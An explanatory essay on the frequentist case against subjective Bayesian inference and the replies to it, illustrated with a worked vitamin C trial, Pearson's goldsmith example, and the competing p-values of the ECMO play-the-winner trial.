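# Objectivity in Statistics: The Frequentist Case Against Subjective Bayesian Inference, and the Replies

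## Two ways to draw a conclusion from data

Statistical inference means drawing general conclusions from limited observations, for instance about all patients with an illness from the patients in one trial. Two schools dominate it. In frequentist inference, statisticians choose methods by how rarely they would mislead over many repetitions. Bayesian inference, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, starts with probabilities for the hypotheses themselves and revises them as data come in. It is called subjective when the starting probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief.

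Frequentists and Bayesians have argued for most of the past century, much of the time about objectivity. Frequentists hold that a scientific conclusion should not depend on what somebody believed before the experiment. Bayesians reply that frequentist results also depend on something personal, what the investigator planned to do, and that an assumption does not threaten objectivity if it is stated openly and justified.

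The Bayesian statisticians Berger and Berry (1988) grant in *Statistical Analysis and the Illusion of Objectivity* that frequentist and Bayesian methods give very similar answers in many applications, perhaps most. The answers differ mainly when researchers test a precise hypothesis, such as "this treatment has no effect at all", or when they analyse data while still collecting them.

In July 2012, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a long-sought elementary particle. Its physicists had used frequentist reasoning to test a precise hypothesis, that the particle did not exist. If that were true, a result so far from expectation would occur by chance only about once in two million times. The Bayesian Tony O'Hagan objected that so strict a standard made sense only if the particle had been extremely improbable beforehand or if a false announcement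 would have had dire consequences (Sprenger 2013, *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference*).

### Two meanings of probability

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that obeys certain rules of arithmetic. For example, if two outcomes can't both happen, the probability of getting one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. These rules don't determine what the number measures.

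On the frequency interpretation, probability measures how often something happens. A coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads if half the tosses in a long series are heads. The simplest version counts only actual tosses, which is a problem because a fair coin tossed exactly once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. Many frequentists therefore appeal to the proportion that would emerge if the tosses went on forever, although nobody can observe an endless series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* covers both versions and the objections to them.

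On the other interpretation, probability measures how confident someone is. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti tied this to betting. A person's degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 0.6 if 60 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays one euro if it rains and nothing otherwise. Someone who priced rain and no rain at 60 cents each would pay 1.20 euros for both bets and collect one euro whatever the weather. Bayesians call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they argue from it that rational degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability.

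The two interpretations differ over what can have a probability. The hypothesis "Vitamin C has no effect on colds" is either true or false, and isn't something that happens with some frequency. A frequentist therefore assigns probabilities only to data, assuming some hypothesis is true, while a Bayesian can also assign a probability to the hypothesis itself.

### The vitamin C trial, worked by a frequentist

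Berger and Berry imagined a small trial of vitamin C against the common cold. The participants are seventeen pairs of people, matched as closely as possible. A coin toss decides which member of each pair receives vitamin C and which receives a placebo, and neither the participants nor the coordinators know who has what. After 24 hours the researchers note which member of each pair has had more relief. Vitamin C does better in 13 pairs and the placebo in 4.

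The null hypothesis is the hypothesis under test, usually that there is no effect. Here it means that vitamin C and the placebo are equally likely to do better in any pair. If it is true and the pairs are independent, the number of pairs in which vitamin C does better has the same probability distribution as the number of heads in 17 tosses of a fair coin.

Seventeen tosses can fall in 2¹⁷ = 131,072 equally likely ways, and 2,380 of these contain exactly 13 heads. The probability of the observed result under the null hypothesis is therefore 2,380 / 131,072, or 0.018. This probability alone is a poor measure of surprise, because in a larger experiment every single outcome is improbable. The frequentist adds the results that would have been at least as strong evidence against the null hypothesis: 14 heads (680 ways), 15 (136), 16 (17) and 17 (1), for a total of 3,214 ways. A two-sided test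 also counts results equally lopsided in favour of the placebo, adding another 3,214.

2 × 3,214 / 131,072 = 0.049

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The investigator's plan for the experiment determines which results count towards this probability, so the same counts of 13 and 4 would give a different p-value under a different plan.

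A significance level is a threshold that the researcher fixes in advance, most often 0.05. Researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value does not exceed the threshold. With 17 pairs, a level of 0.05 means rejecting the null hypothesis if vitamin C wins in 0 to 4 pairs or in 13 to 17. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and its probability under this rule is 0.049. The error rate cannot get closer to 0.05 without exceeding it, because also rejecting at 5 and 12 wins would raise it to 0.14.

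The opposite mistake, keeping a null hypothesis that is false, is a Type II error. The power of a test is its probability of avoiding that mistake, and it depends on the size of the real effect. If vitamin C truly came out ahead in 75% of pairs, the rule above would detect the effect 57% of the time. If the true figure were 60%, the rule would detect it only 13% of the time, so a trial this small would usually miss a modest effect. Type I and Type II error rates are both error probabilities, which measure how often a method would give a particular kind of wrong answer if researchers repeated the experiment many times.

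Frequentists also estimate unknown quantities. Let θ (theta) stand for the probability that vitamin C does better in a randomly chosen pair, so that the null hypothesis is θ = 0.5. A confidence interval contains all the values of θ that a test would not reject. For 13 successes in 17, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.501 to 0.932, which barely excludes 0.5, consistent with a p-value just below 0.05. Over many repetitions of the experiment, at least 95% of the intervals produced this way would contain the true θ. This does not mean that θ has a 95% probability of lying between 0.501 and 0.932, since frequentists do not assign probabilities to θ.

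### The same trial, worked by a Bayesian

A Bayesian needs a prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses or parameter values before anyone sees the data. Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to vitamin C having no effect (θ exactly 0.5) and spreads the other half evenly over values of θ from 0.1 to 0.9. Under this prior, if vitamin C does have an effect, every success rate from 10% to 90% is equally plausible and any rate outside that range is ruled out. A different prior would lead to a different conclusion.

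The data enter through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis, viewed as a function of the hypothesis. For 13 successes and 4 failures it is 2,380 × θ¹³ × (1 − θ)⁴. Some of its values are:

| Value of θ | Probability of 13 successes in 17 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 |
| 0.6 | 0.080 |
| 0.7 | 0.187 |
| 0.8 | 0.209 |
| 0.9 | 0.060 |

The peak, 0.223, lies at θ = 13/17, about 0.76. The data are some twelve times as probable there as under the null hypothesis. But "some effect" is not the claim that θ equals 13/17. It covers the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the Bayesian has to average the likelihood over that range in the proportions that the prior lays down. The range is 0.8 wide, so an even spread has height 1/0.8, and the average is

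(1/0.8) × ∫ 2,380 θ¹³ (1 − θ)⁴ dθ, taken from 0.1 to 0.9, = 0.0675

This is far below the peak, largely because half of the spread lies under 0.5, where vitamin C would do harm and 13 successes would hardly ever occur.

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Here it is 0.0675 / 0.0182, or about 3.7 in favour of an effect. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the data equal the odds before seeing them multiplied by the Bayes factor. The prior odds were even, so the odds on an effect are now 3.7 to 1, and the probability of no effect is 1 / (1 + 3.7) = 0.21. These updated probabilities make up the posterior.

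Berger and Berry see a practical advantage in the Bayes factor. An investigator can publish it without stating a prior probability for the null hypothesis, and each reader can multiply it by their own prior odds. The Bayes factor still depends partly on prior opinion, because the 0.0675 was calculated using the spread from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Why 0.049 and 0.21 answer different questions

The same 17 pairs have now yielded a p-value that many journals would print as significant and a posterior probability of about one in five that vitamin C does nothing. Both calculations are correct. The p-value is a probability of data, assuming the null hypothesis is true, while the posterior is the probability of the null hypothesis, given the data and a prior. The p-value also includes the results from 14 to 17 and from 0 to 4, which did not occur, whereas the posterior uses only the observed 13.

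Readers often confuse the two, and Sprenger gives a medical example of how large the resulting error can be. A blood donor tests positive for HIV on a test that is correct 99% of the time, whether or not the donor is infected, and one person in 10,000 carries the virus. The result looks like strong evidence of infection because a healthy donor would have only a 1% chance of testing positive, but the probability that this donor is infected is also only about 1%. Among a million donors, about 100 would be infected, and 99 of them would test positive, along with roughly 10,000 healthy donors.

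Some frequentists do not accept that the example counts against them. Sprenger reports the reply of the econometrician Aris Spanos: a donor's infection is an event in a population with a known rate, whereas a scientific hypothesis describes the mechanism that produces the data. Nobody drew "vitamin C has no effect" at random from a collection of hypotheses of which a known share are true. The objection is serious. Bayesians answer that the prior need not be a frequency, and this is the central disagreement between the two sides.

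Hubbard and Bayarri (2003), in *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)*, suggest simulating a long series of tests on new drugs, half of which work, and picking out the tests with a p-value close to 0.05. Typically about half of those tests are of drugs that do nothing. The exact share depends on how effective the working drugs are, but it cannot fall below about 22%. A p-value near 0.05 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, provided that about half the drugs work. This assumption serves as a prior, and a frequentist can accept every step of the simulation and still deny that anyone knows the corresponding figure for vitamin C.

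### Divisions within each school

The frequentist school has two founding traditions that disagree about what a test is for. Ronald Fisher, the British geneticist and statistician whose textbooks spread significance testing through the sciences, treated the p-value from a single experiment as evidence against the null hypothesis, with smaller values giving stronger evidence. A very small p-value means that either something exceptionally rare has happened or the null hypothesis is false. Fisher's tests had no explicit alternative hypothesis, so they had no Type II error or power. He found 5% a convenient threshold but was content for others to use 2% or 1%, and he regarded any verdict as provisional.

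In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gave up on evidence from single tests and looked instead for rules of behaviour that ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". The researcher names an alternative hypothesis, fixes the Type I error rate before seeing the data, and then picks the test with the greatest power at that rate. The two kinds of error can be controlled mathematically, but mathematics cannot determine which matters more. Neyman and Pearson compared this to asking whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and left the balance to the investigator.

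Modern practice mixes the two, usually without acknowledging it, and Hubbard and Bayarri trace much confusion to the mixture. A common error is to read the p-value as a Type I error rate. The vitamin C trial makes this error easy to make because both numbers are 0.049, but they are equal only because a result of 13 wins is at the edge of the rejection region. If vitamin C had won in 16 pairs, the p-value would have been 0.0003, while the error rate of the rule would still have been 0.049. Both traditions calculate with the probabilities of results that might have occurred, and both exclude personal degrees of belief from the analysis.

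Bayesians disagree about where the prior should come from. For subjective Bayesians, it expresses what a person, often an expert in the field, believes. Goldstein, in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, argues that no other approach is feasible for many important practical problems. Others, who usually call themselves objective Bayesians, use a default prior, which is chosen by a formal rule instead of from someone's beliefs. Using a default prior is the older practice. As Berger (2004) points out in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, Bayes and the French mathematician Laplace both used a constant prior, and the subjective school became prominent only in the later twentieth century. The vitamin C calculation draws on both approaches. Some Bayesians count the starting probability of 1/2 as objective because it treats the two hypotheses alike. The upper limit of 0.9 can't be justified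 this way, and Berger and Berry call it an "unambiguously subjective input".

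## What the objectivity argument says, and what "objective" has to mean for it to work

Frequentists object to subjective inputs such as the upper limit of 0.9. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A scientific conclusion should not depend on who draws it.
2. In subjective Bayesian inference the conclusion depends on the prior, and people have different priors.
3. Error probabilities belong to the method, whoever uses it, and other people can check them.
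4. Science should therefore use methods with known error probabilities and avoid subjective Bayesian inference.

This is a reconstruction from several writers, some of whom left more room for personal judgement than the list suggests.

### The frequentist sources

Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, attacked the habit of assuming that all values of an unknown quantity are equally probable when nobody knows anything about it. ("Inverse probability" was an older name for Bayesian reasoning.) He called this choice of prior "just as arbitrary as any other could be". Suppose someone knows nothing about θ, vitamin C's success rate, and spreads their belief evenly from 0 to 1, which gives a 50% chance that θ is below 0.5. They could equally well have spread it evenly over θ², the probability that vitamin C does better in two pairs running. That would make the chance 25%, and knowing nothing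 about θ gives them no reason to prefer either answer.

Fisher wanted statements that hold whatever the prior. In his example, a sample of four pairs of measurements has a correlation of 0.99, where correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. If the true correlation in the population were 0.765, a sample of four would reach 0.99 only about 5% of the time, so Fisher's rule sets 0.765 as a lower limit for the true value. Applied to every sample, the rule sets the limit too high in 5% of them, whatever the true correlations are and whatever anyone believed about them.

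Fisher saw that a Bayesian with a suitable prior could assign a 10% probability to the true correlation being below 0.765, and he found no contradiction with his 5%. The Bayesian's figure applies only to samples with a correlation of exactly 0.99, from populations that vary as the prior specifies, while Fisher's applies to all the samples on which anyone uses the rule. He thought his figure more useful because samples in practice all give different values. A researcher with a single sample may still care more about samples like that one.

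Fisher objected to priors with no records behind them, but he accepted Bayes' theorem where real prior knowledge exists. In that case, he wrote in *The Nature of Probability* (1958), the Bayesian answer would replace his own, which would have ignored part of the data. His example of such knowledge was a registrar's birth records showing 51% boys. The probability that an expected child is a boy is then 51%, unless someone can pick out a relevant subgroup. If the child is a first birth and the records show a different share of boys among first births, the registrar must use that share. Anyone with the same records would arrive at the same figure.

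Egon Pearson's reasons were more practical. In *Some Thoughts on Statistical Inference*, Pearson (1962) recalled that he and Neyman knew people draw on earlier knowledge, but found it "so rarely possible to give sure numerical values" to it. They used only probabilities that they could relate to frequencies, and left matters such as the significance level to personal judgement. Pearson also distrusted introspection. If he stated a prior twice, having learned nothing in between and forgotten his first figures, he might give widely different numbers, because he would be guessing.

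Pearson showed how much a prior can matter with an example from Leonard J. Savage, an American statistician and leading advocate of subjective Bayesian inference. King Hiero suspects his goldsmiths of mixing lead or silver into his gold crown. Archimedes weighs the crown in air and in water and obtains a measurement that would average 0 for pure gold, with a random error of about 0.25. Pearson gave the king several priors. In one, cheating is four times as probable as honesty, and all degrees of adulteration up to a limit are equally plausible. In another, cheating and honesty are equally probable, but a cheat would almost certainly have used a lot of base metal.

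If the king hangs the goldsmiths once the odds on guilt reach 10 to 1, he does so at a measurement of 0.61 under the first prior but not until 0.85 under the second. At 0.7, between these thresholds, Pearson's formula gives odds on guilt of about 25 to 1 under the first prior and less than 2 to 1 under the second. The p-value is 0.005 in both cases.

Pearson did not treat this as a refutation. He asked whether such a model needs numbers that do not really exist, or is valuable because it makes the king consider questions he would otherwise have missed. The verdict also depends on the king's idea of justice. Savage pointed out to Pearson that a king of that era would probably have hanged the goldsmiths unless the odds on their innocence were very high.

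Later writers worried about whose opinions would enter the analysis. The British statistician David Cox imagined a group of surgeons who are 99% sure that an operation works, while nobody asks where the 99% came from. He wanted researchers to use prior information when they design an experiment and to keep it out of the analysis. The philosopher of science Mayo (2018) quotes this from her conversation with Cox in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*. In medicine, *Bayesians in clinical trials* (Moyé, 2007) granted that the Bayesian perspective has much to offer but complained of "prior 'disinformation'". *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism* (Sprenger, 2017) quotes Moyé's warning that opinion that cannot get through the "evidence-based" front door "will sneak in through the back door" of the prior.

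The same worry arose in 2026, after the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in clinical trials. Four experienced trial analysts, Evans, Fleming, Janes and Dodd, warned in the medical journal *JAMA* of a "loss of objectivity" if drug companies or investigators bring their own priors. In a blog reply, *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, the Bayesian statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) agreed that a bad prior can produce a bad posterior, but pointed out that "the prior is based on evidence too". He dislikes the term "prior belief" unless people also call the other parts of a statistical model beliefs. The original argument therefore applies only to Bayesians whose priors express personal opinion.

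### What subjective Bayesians claim for themselves

In a 1959 London lecture, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), Savage said that the role of subjective probability was, in a sense, "to make statistics less subjective". Under frequentist theory, users choose whichever they like best among tests and intervals with different patterns of error rates. Savage thought that subjective probability makes such judgements far less arbitrary because it requires them to be coherent.

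Coherent people avoid Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Coherence determines how they get from prior to posterior but leaves the choice of prior almost free. In the vitamin C trial, a prior probability of 50% that vitamin C has no effect fell to 21%. With the same Bayes factor, a prior of 99% must fall to 96%, and both are coherent. Someone who started at 50%, accepted the Bayes factor and was still 90% sure of no effect would be incoherent.

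Savage admitted that subjective probabilities, like the price at which someone would sell their car, are vague and offer a "temptation to dishonesty". People use such prices anyway, and he thought they should use subjective probabilities too. He rejected the demand that sound reasoning lead from given evidence to a single right conclusion. In his view, whatever objectivity science has comes from different opinions tending to converge as evidence accumulates.

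When people asked the British statistician Dennis Lindley how he knew that he had the right prior, he replied that he did not know what "right" meant there: "The Bayesian theory is about coherence, not about right or wrong." Joseph Kadane, another subjective Bayesian, answered the charge of subjectivity by arguing that a statistician who admits that a model is personal has to persuade others that its assumptions are reasonable, whereas "to claim objectivity is to try to coerce you into consenting".

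Mayo, who quotes both Lindley and Kadane, objects that a person can be consistently wrong. This is a strong objection to Lindley's position, under which the only way to criticise a coherent prior is to disagree with it. Kadane's position is easier to defend, but persuading others requires reasons, which past data or an accepted theory might supply but coherence does not.

### Seven senses of "objective"

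Whether the argument succeeds depends on what its first premise requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* (2014) distinguishes objective products of science, such as theories that represent the world accurately, from objective processes, which do not depend on a scientist's values or biases. The frequentist argument is about processes, and an impartial process is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching a true conclusion.

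Processes can also be objective in different ways. Sprenger adapts the philosopher Heather Douglas's classification to statistics and uses seven senses of objectivity in his argument.

| Sense | What it requires | Can subjective Bayesian inference meet it, according to Sprenger? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Different people reach the same judgement | No, since their priors differ |
| Freedom from values | No values or personal judgements enter the reasoning | No |
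| Standard procedure | Everyone follows a fixed protocol and gets the same result | No, since analysts choose their priors |
| Detachment | Values may play a part but do not replace evidence | Yes, if experience or theory justifies the prior |
| Balance | The analyst avoids extreme positions | Yes, if critics can challenge and vary the prior |
| Openness to criticism | Others can challenge the result by shared standards | Yes, because the prior is in plain view |
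| Stability | The result holds under different assumptions | Yes, if analysts try several priors |

The frequentist argument relies on agreement, freedom from values and standard procedure. Sprenger claims that ordinary significance testing also falls short of these three because it too involves judgement. He then questions whether they are as valuable as the argument assumes.

A shared protocol gives everyone the same answer, but he thinks it has also encouraged researchers to apply significance tests mindlessly and to bury useful results that missed the threshold. Scientists with different training and experience may have good reasons for different assumptions, so disagreement at the start of an inquiry is not a fault. Agreement is worth more after researchers have exchanged arguments and combined their findings.

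Sprenger holds that complete freedom from values is impossible. Anyone deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to act on has to consider the harm of being wrong, as King Hiero did. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Douglas proposed replacing value freedom with detachment, under which a drug company may care about its product but must not use its hopes in place of data.

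Sprenger concedes that standard procedures may have merit in politicised or bias-prone research, which includes the setting that worries Moyé and the *JAMA* critics. A company with a lot of money riding on a trial has a motive to choose a favourable prior, and a fixed protocol limits what it can do.

His main example of openness to criticism is a dispute about precognition. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments testing whether people respond to events that have not yet happened, and eight gave statistically significant results. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed the data with Bayes factors and found that the evidence did not favour precognition. Bem and two co-authors replied that the critics' prior gave a 6% chance to effects larger than 10 standard deviations, whereas typical effects in psychology are about a quarter of a standard deviation. With a prior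 concentrated on small effects, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect in the first experiment rose from 1.6 to 4.9.

The two teams still disagreed, but they could see that much of their dispute was about how large such effects might plausibly be. Sprenger doubts that frequentist statistics would have allowed such a productive debate. His comparison is mostly with routine significance testing, so it is a weaker objection to frequentists who require more of a test.

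### Mayo's requirements for an objective inquiry

Deborah Mayo is the leading frequentist of this kind. She does not define objectivity as agreement either. Mayo (2014), in *Objective/subjective, dirty hands and all that*, told a commenter that a model could have the whole world's consent and still be irrelevant for finding things out. Nor does she ask for methods free of human choices. She has three requirements for an objective procedure of inquiry:

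1. **Relevance.** The procedure bears on the question. An uncontroversial measurement is not enough if it does not help to solve the problem.
2. **Reliable capability.** The procedure does not routinely declare a problem solved when it is unsolved or wrongly solved.
3. **Ability to learn from error.** If the inquiry fails, the procedure helps to find out why.

The demand for reliable capability brings in error probabilities. Mayo's example is a test too insensitive to find the effect in question. The vitamin C trial would be such a test if the true success rate were 60%, because it would miss the effect 87% of the time. A researcher might choose so small a trial because money is short, or because they hope to find nothing, and then announce that vitamin C has no effect worth mentioning. The choice is personal, but anyone can calculate the 87% miss rate and reject the conclusion without knowing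 the motive.

This changes the first premise so that a conclusion may depend on somebody's choices, provided that others can work out how those choices affected it. The argument then depends mainly on the claim that error probabilities can be checked and priors cannot. Mayo cites Pearson's fear that his own priors would be guesswork, since he found it hard to see how anyone could test them by experiment. This objection is strongest against priors produced by introspection. If a prior is built from earlier trials, other researchers can compare what it implies about effect sizes with the trial records.

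### How strongly people believe a claim and how well they have tested it

Mayo's main distinction is between how probable or plausible a claim is and how thoroughly researchers have probed it for error. A severe test would probably have exposed the claim's error if the claim were false. Her example is general relativity, which predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by 1.75 seconds of arc. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington led the effort to test this during the 1919 solar eclipse. When asked what he would have thought if Eddington had not found the effect, Einstein replied that he would have felt sorry for the dear Lord, because the theory was correct. Einstein was very confident in the theory, yet he would have known that the prediction had not passed a severe test before 1919.

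Suppose the vitamin C trial had only three pairs. Even if vitamin C did better in all three, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × 1/8 = 0.25, so a test at the 0.05 level could never reject the null hypothesis, whether or not vitamin C had an effect.

Suppose a reader was 95% sure beforehand that vitamin C does nothing, and the trial then favours vitamin C by two pairs to one. The probability of that result is 0.375 if there is no effect, and 0.295 if there is an effect and the prior spreads θ evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 as before. The Bayes factor is 0.375 / 0.295, or about 1.3 in favour of no effect, which raises the reader's confidence from 95% to 96%. This reader considers it highly probable that vitamin C does nothing, although the trial had no chance of rejecting that claim.

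Bayesians can reply that their method accounts for this. Savage held that the likelihood "tells all that the experiment has to tell", and here it shows that the experiment contributed almost nothing. Nearly all of the 96% came from the prior. A trial with 1,000 pairs would almost certainly detect a true success rate of 60%, and if the pairs split 500 to 500, the Bayes factor is about 20 in favour of no effect. A reader who began at 50% would reach 56% after the three-pair trial and 95% after the large one.

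| Trial | Chance of detecting a 60% success rate | Bayes factor for no effect | Belief in no effect, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pairs, split 2 to 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 1,000 pairs, split 500 to 500 | Almost 100% | 20 | 95% |

In these cases, the Bayes factor reflects the quality of the test. A Bayesian who reports it separately from the posterior can therefore keep Mayo's two questions apart, though not completely, because the Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the person expected. Someone who expected any effect of vitamin C to be tiny would get a Bayes factor well below 20 from the large trial.

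Mayo has a further objection that a better choice of prior does not remove. She argues that an analysis using only priors and likelihoods leaves out the sampling distribution, the probabilities of all the results the method could have produced, which is needed to calculate error probabilities. Two researchers may both get 13 successes and 4 failures when one had planned on 17 pairs and the other had intended to continue until the result looked convincing. Their likelihoods for θ are proportional, so a Bayesian who uses the same prior for both draws the same conclusion. But the second researcher's method had a greater chance of producing an apparent effect where none existed.

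## Working out a p-value: how the answer depends on the plan of the experiment

To calculate a p-value from the counts of 13 and 4, a statistician must first specify four things that the counts don't determine: which results the experiment could have produced, how to rank them from least to most extreme, what rule ended the data collection, and whether to count effects in one direction or both.

The simplest part of the plan is the direction of the test. The vitamin C trial gave 0.049 because the calculation also counted trials in which the placebo did at least as well as vitamin C did in this one. A researcher who asks only whether vitamin C helps leaves those trials out and gets 3,214 / 131,072, or 0.025. The researcher has to choose the direction before seeing the data. Someone who waits to see which treatment is ahead and then tests only in that direction will report 0.025 or less in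 4.9% of trials of a useless treatment, twice as often as the p-value implies.

### The same 13 and 4 under two other plans

The figure of 0.049 also assumes that the researchers had decided in advance on 17 pairs. Berger and Berry consider the same data under a different plan, in which the researchers continue until each treatment has won at least 4 pairs. The trial would then have stopped at pair 17, with the placebo's fourth win. Under this plan, the possible results are trials of different lengths, the shortest being 8 pairs. A trial runs long only when one treatment rarely wins, so longer trials are more extreme.

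The p-value is therefore the probability that the trial lasts 17 pairs or more. That happens only if one of the treatments has won 3 pairs or fewer after 16. Sixteen coin tosses can fall in 65,536 ways, of which 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 = 697 contain at most three heads. Either treatment could be the loser, so the number doubles:

2 × 697 / 65,536 = 0.021

This is less than half the original p-value. With 17 pairs fixed in advance, the placebo's four wins could fall anywhere, which allows 2,380 orders. Under the new plan the fourth win has to come last, which leaves 560 orders.

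In Berger and Berry's other plan, the researchers look at the results after 17 pairs. They stop and reject the null hypothesis if vitamin C has won at most 4 pairs or at least 13. Otherwise they add 27 pairs, and reject if vitamin C has won at most 15 or at least 29 of the 44. Either rule alone would have an error rate of 0.049. Using both, if vitamin C has no effect, the researchers would reject the null hypothesis in 4.9% of trials at the first look and another 3.6% at the second. The p-value for 13 wins in 17 is therefore 0.085, even though the trial stopped at the first look. Planning more stages would raise the p-value further, and with enough of them it would come close to 1.

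The p-value of 0.085 also depends on how the statistician ranks results from most to least extreme. The calculation counts 29 wins in 44 (66%) as at least as extreme as 13 in 17 (76%). One could reasonably rank every rejection at the first look above every rejection that needed a second stage. The sum would then include no second-stage results, and the p-value would return to 0.049. It would no longer match the plan's error rate, because the plan would still reject a true null hypothesis in 8.5% of trials.

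| Plan | p-value, both directions | p-value, vitamin C better only |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 17 pairs | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| Stop once each treatment has won 4 pairs | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| Look after 17 pairs, perhaps go on to 44 | 0.085 | 0.042 |

Frequentists who want to look at the data early usually set a stricter threshold for the early looks, so that the error rate of the whole plan stays at 0.05. According to Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, researchers must fix the schedule beforehand, and one common scheme requires a result about four standard deviations from expectation at the first looks. In a 17-pair first stage, one side would have to win all 17 pairs to reach that threshold, whereas 13 wins is 2.2 standard deviations from the expected 8.5.

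### The ECMO trial and its urn

Berger and Berry invented their plans to make a point, but a real trial at the University of Michigan had a plan so unusual that statisticians could not agree on its p-value. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a form of heart-lung support in which a pump draws blood from the body, passes it through an artificial lung and returns it, so that the patient's own lungs can rest. Earlier studies without control groups had suggested that ECMO saved many newborns with severe respiratory failure.

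Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, felt compelled to run a randomised trial but did not want to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from every second baby. They admitted babies whose risk of dying they put at 80% or more, and chose an adaptive rule called randomised play-the-winner. It works like drawing balls from an urn:

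1. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment.
2. For each baby, the statisticians draw a ball, assign that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, they add one for the other treatment.

Later babies are therefore more likely to receive the more successful treatment. Once the statisticians have added ten balls of one kind, randomisation ends and every baby after that receives the more successful treatment.

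The first baby drew ECMO and survived. The second drew conventional treatment and died, so the urn now held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight babies all drew ECMO and survived, which brought the number of added ECMO balls to ten. Two more babies then received ECMO and survived. In all, eleven babies received ECMO and survived, and one received conventional treatment and died. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that it would have been better to start with two or three balls of each kind, since that would probably have put more than one baby in the control group.

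Published accounts of the plan differ slightly. According to the trial paper's abstract, all eleven ECMO babies were randomly chosen, but according to its discussion, the stopping condition was met after ten patients. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, described a trial with the number of patients fixed in advance at ten. The ten-ball rule and the ten-patient rule stop this trial at the same baby. With more mixed results, the ten-ball rule could have continued to as many as 19 babies, so the two rules allow different sets of possible results.

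### Five p-values from twelve babies

Begg (1990), in *On inferences from Wei's biased coin design for clinical trials*, compared five p-values for these data. They differ in whether the calculation accounts for the urn and in which features of the actual trial are held fixed in listing the results that could have occurred.

| p-value | Accounts for the urn? | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | No | The order of survivals and deaths |
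| 0.051 | Yes | The order of survivals and deaths |
| 0.083 | No | The number of deaths and the size of each group |
| 0.28 | Yes | The number of deaths and the size of each group |
| 0.62 | Yes | The order of survivals and deaths, and the size of each group |

If a fair coin had assigned each baby, all eleven survivors would have landed in the ECMO group with probability 1/2,048, or 0.0005. Doubling this to include the opposite extreme gives a p-value of 0.001.

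**0.051.** Wei (1988), in *Exact 2-Sample Permutation Tests Based on the Randomized Play-the-Winner Rule*, used the urn's probabilities. If the treatments are equally good, each baby would have had the same outcome on either, so the order of survivals and deaths stays as it was and only the draws vary. The probability of the actual draws is

1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13 = 1/26

All eleven survivors also receive ECMO in the sequence where the baby who died receives it too, and the urn gives that sequence a probability of 1/78. Adding the probability of the observed sequence gives a p-value of 0.051. This includes only results that favour ECMO, and including the opposite extreme would double it to 0.10.

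Fisher's exact test, the conventional method for small tables of counts, gives a p-value of 0.083. It takes as given that one baby died and one baby had conventional treatment. The probability that they were the same baby is 1/12.

**0.28.** Begg kept these totals but used the urn. If the only control baby had survived, or a baby on ECMO had died, the urn would have gained conventional balls, and later babies would probably have drawn them. So among trials with exactly one control and one death, the baby who died is the control in more than one in twelve.

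The p-value of **0.62** comes from a calculation that also fixes the death at the second baby, and compares how probable it is that each of the twelve was the only control. Under the urn scheme, the second baby is 66 times as likely as the first to be the only control, and each of the other ten is 4 times as likely as the first. The p-value is therefore 66 / (66 + 1 + 40) = 66/107.

The p-value is 0.051 or 0.62 depending only on whether the group sizes are fixed. In *Exact statistical analysis for response-adaptive clinical trials*, Baas, Jacko and Villar (2024) recount a disagreement between Begg and another statistician, Thomas Fleming, over whether to fix them. Begg recommended fixing them because he thought statisticians should not compare a result with trials that were much more or less informative. If all twelve babies had received ECMO, for example, the trial would have had no control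 group. Fleming objected that fixing the sizes might discard information about the treatment effect. The urn makes a treatment more likely to be assigned after it succeeds, so it tends to produce unequal groups when one treatment is better. The eleven-to-one split is therefore evidence of a difference between the treatments.

Fleming's objection is strong in this case. If a test holds fixed that only the second baby died and that only one baby was a control, the actual result is the most favourable to ECMO that could have occurred, so the p-value could never have been below 0.62. The other calculations that use the urn have a milder version of the same problem. With this order of outcomes, Wei's test could not have given a p-value below 0.051, so the best possible result was the one that, according to Begg, Wei called "almost significant".

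Begg worked with twelve patients, but Baas and colleagues calculate exact tests for trials of 960, so the arithmetic is no longer an obstacle. They confirm that ignoring an adaptive rule can inflate the rate of false positives. Statisticians still have to choose what a test should fix. For the adaptive rule that Baas and colleagues studied, a test that fixes only the total number of successes had more power almost everywhere than one that fixes nothing.

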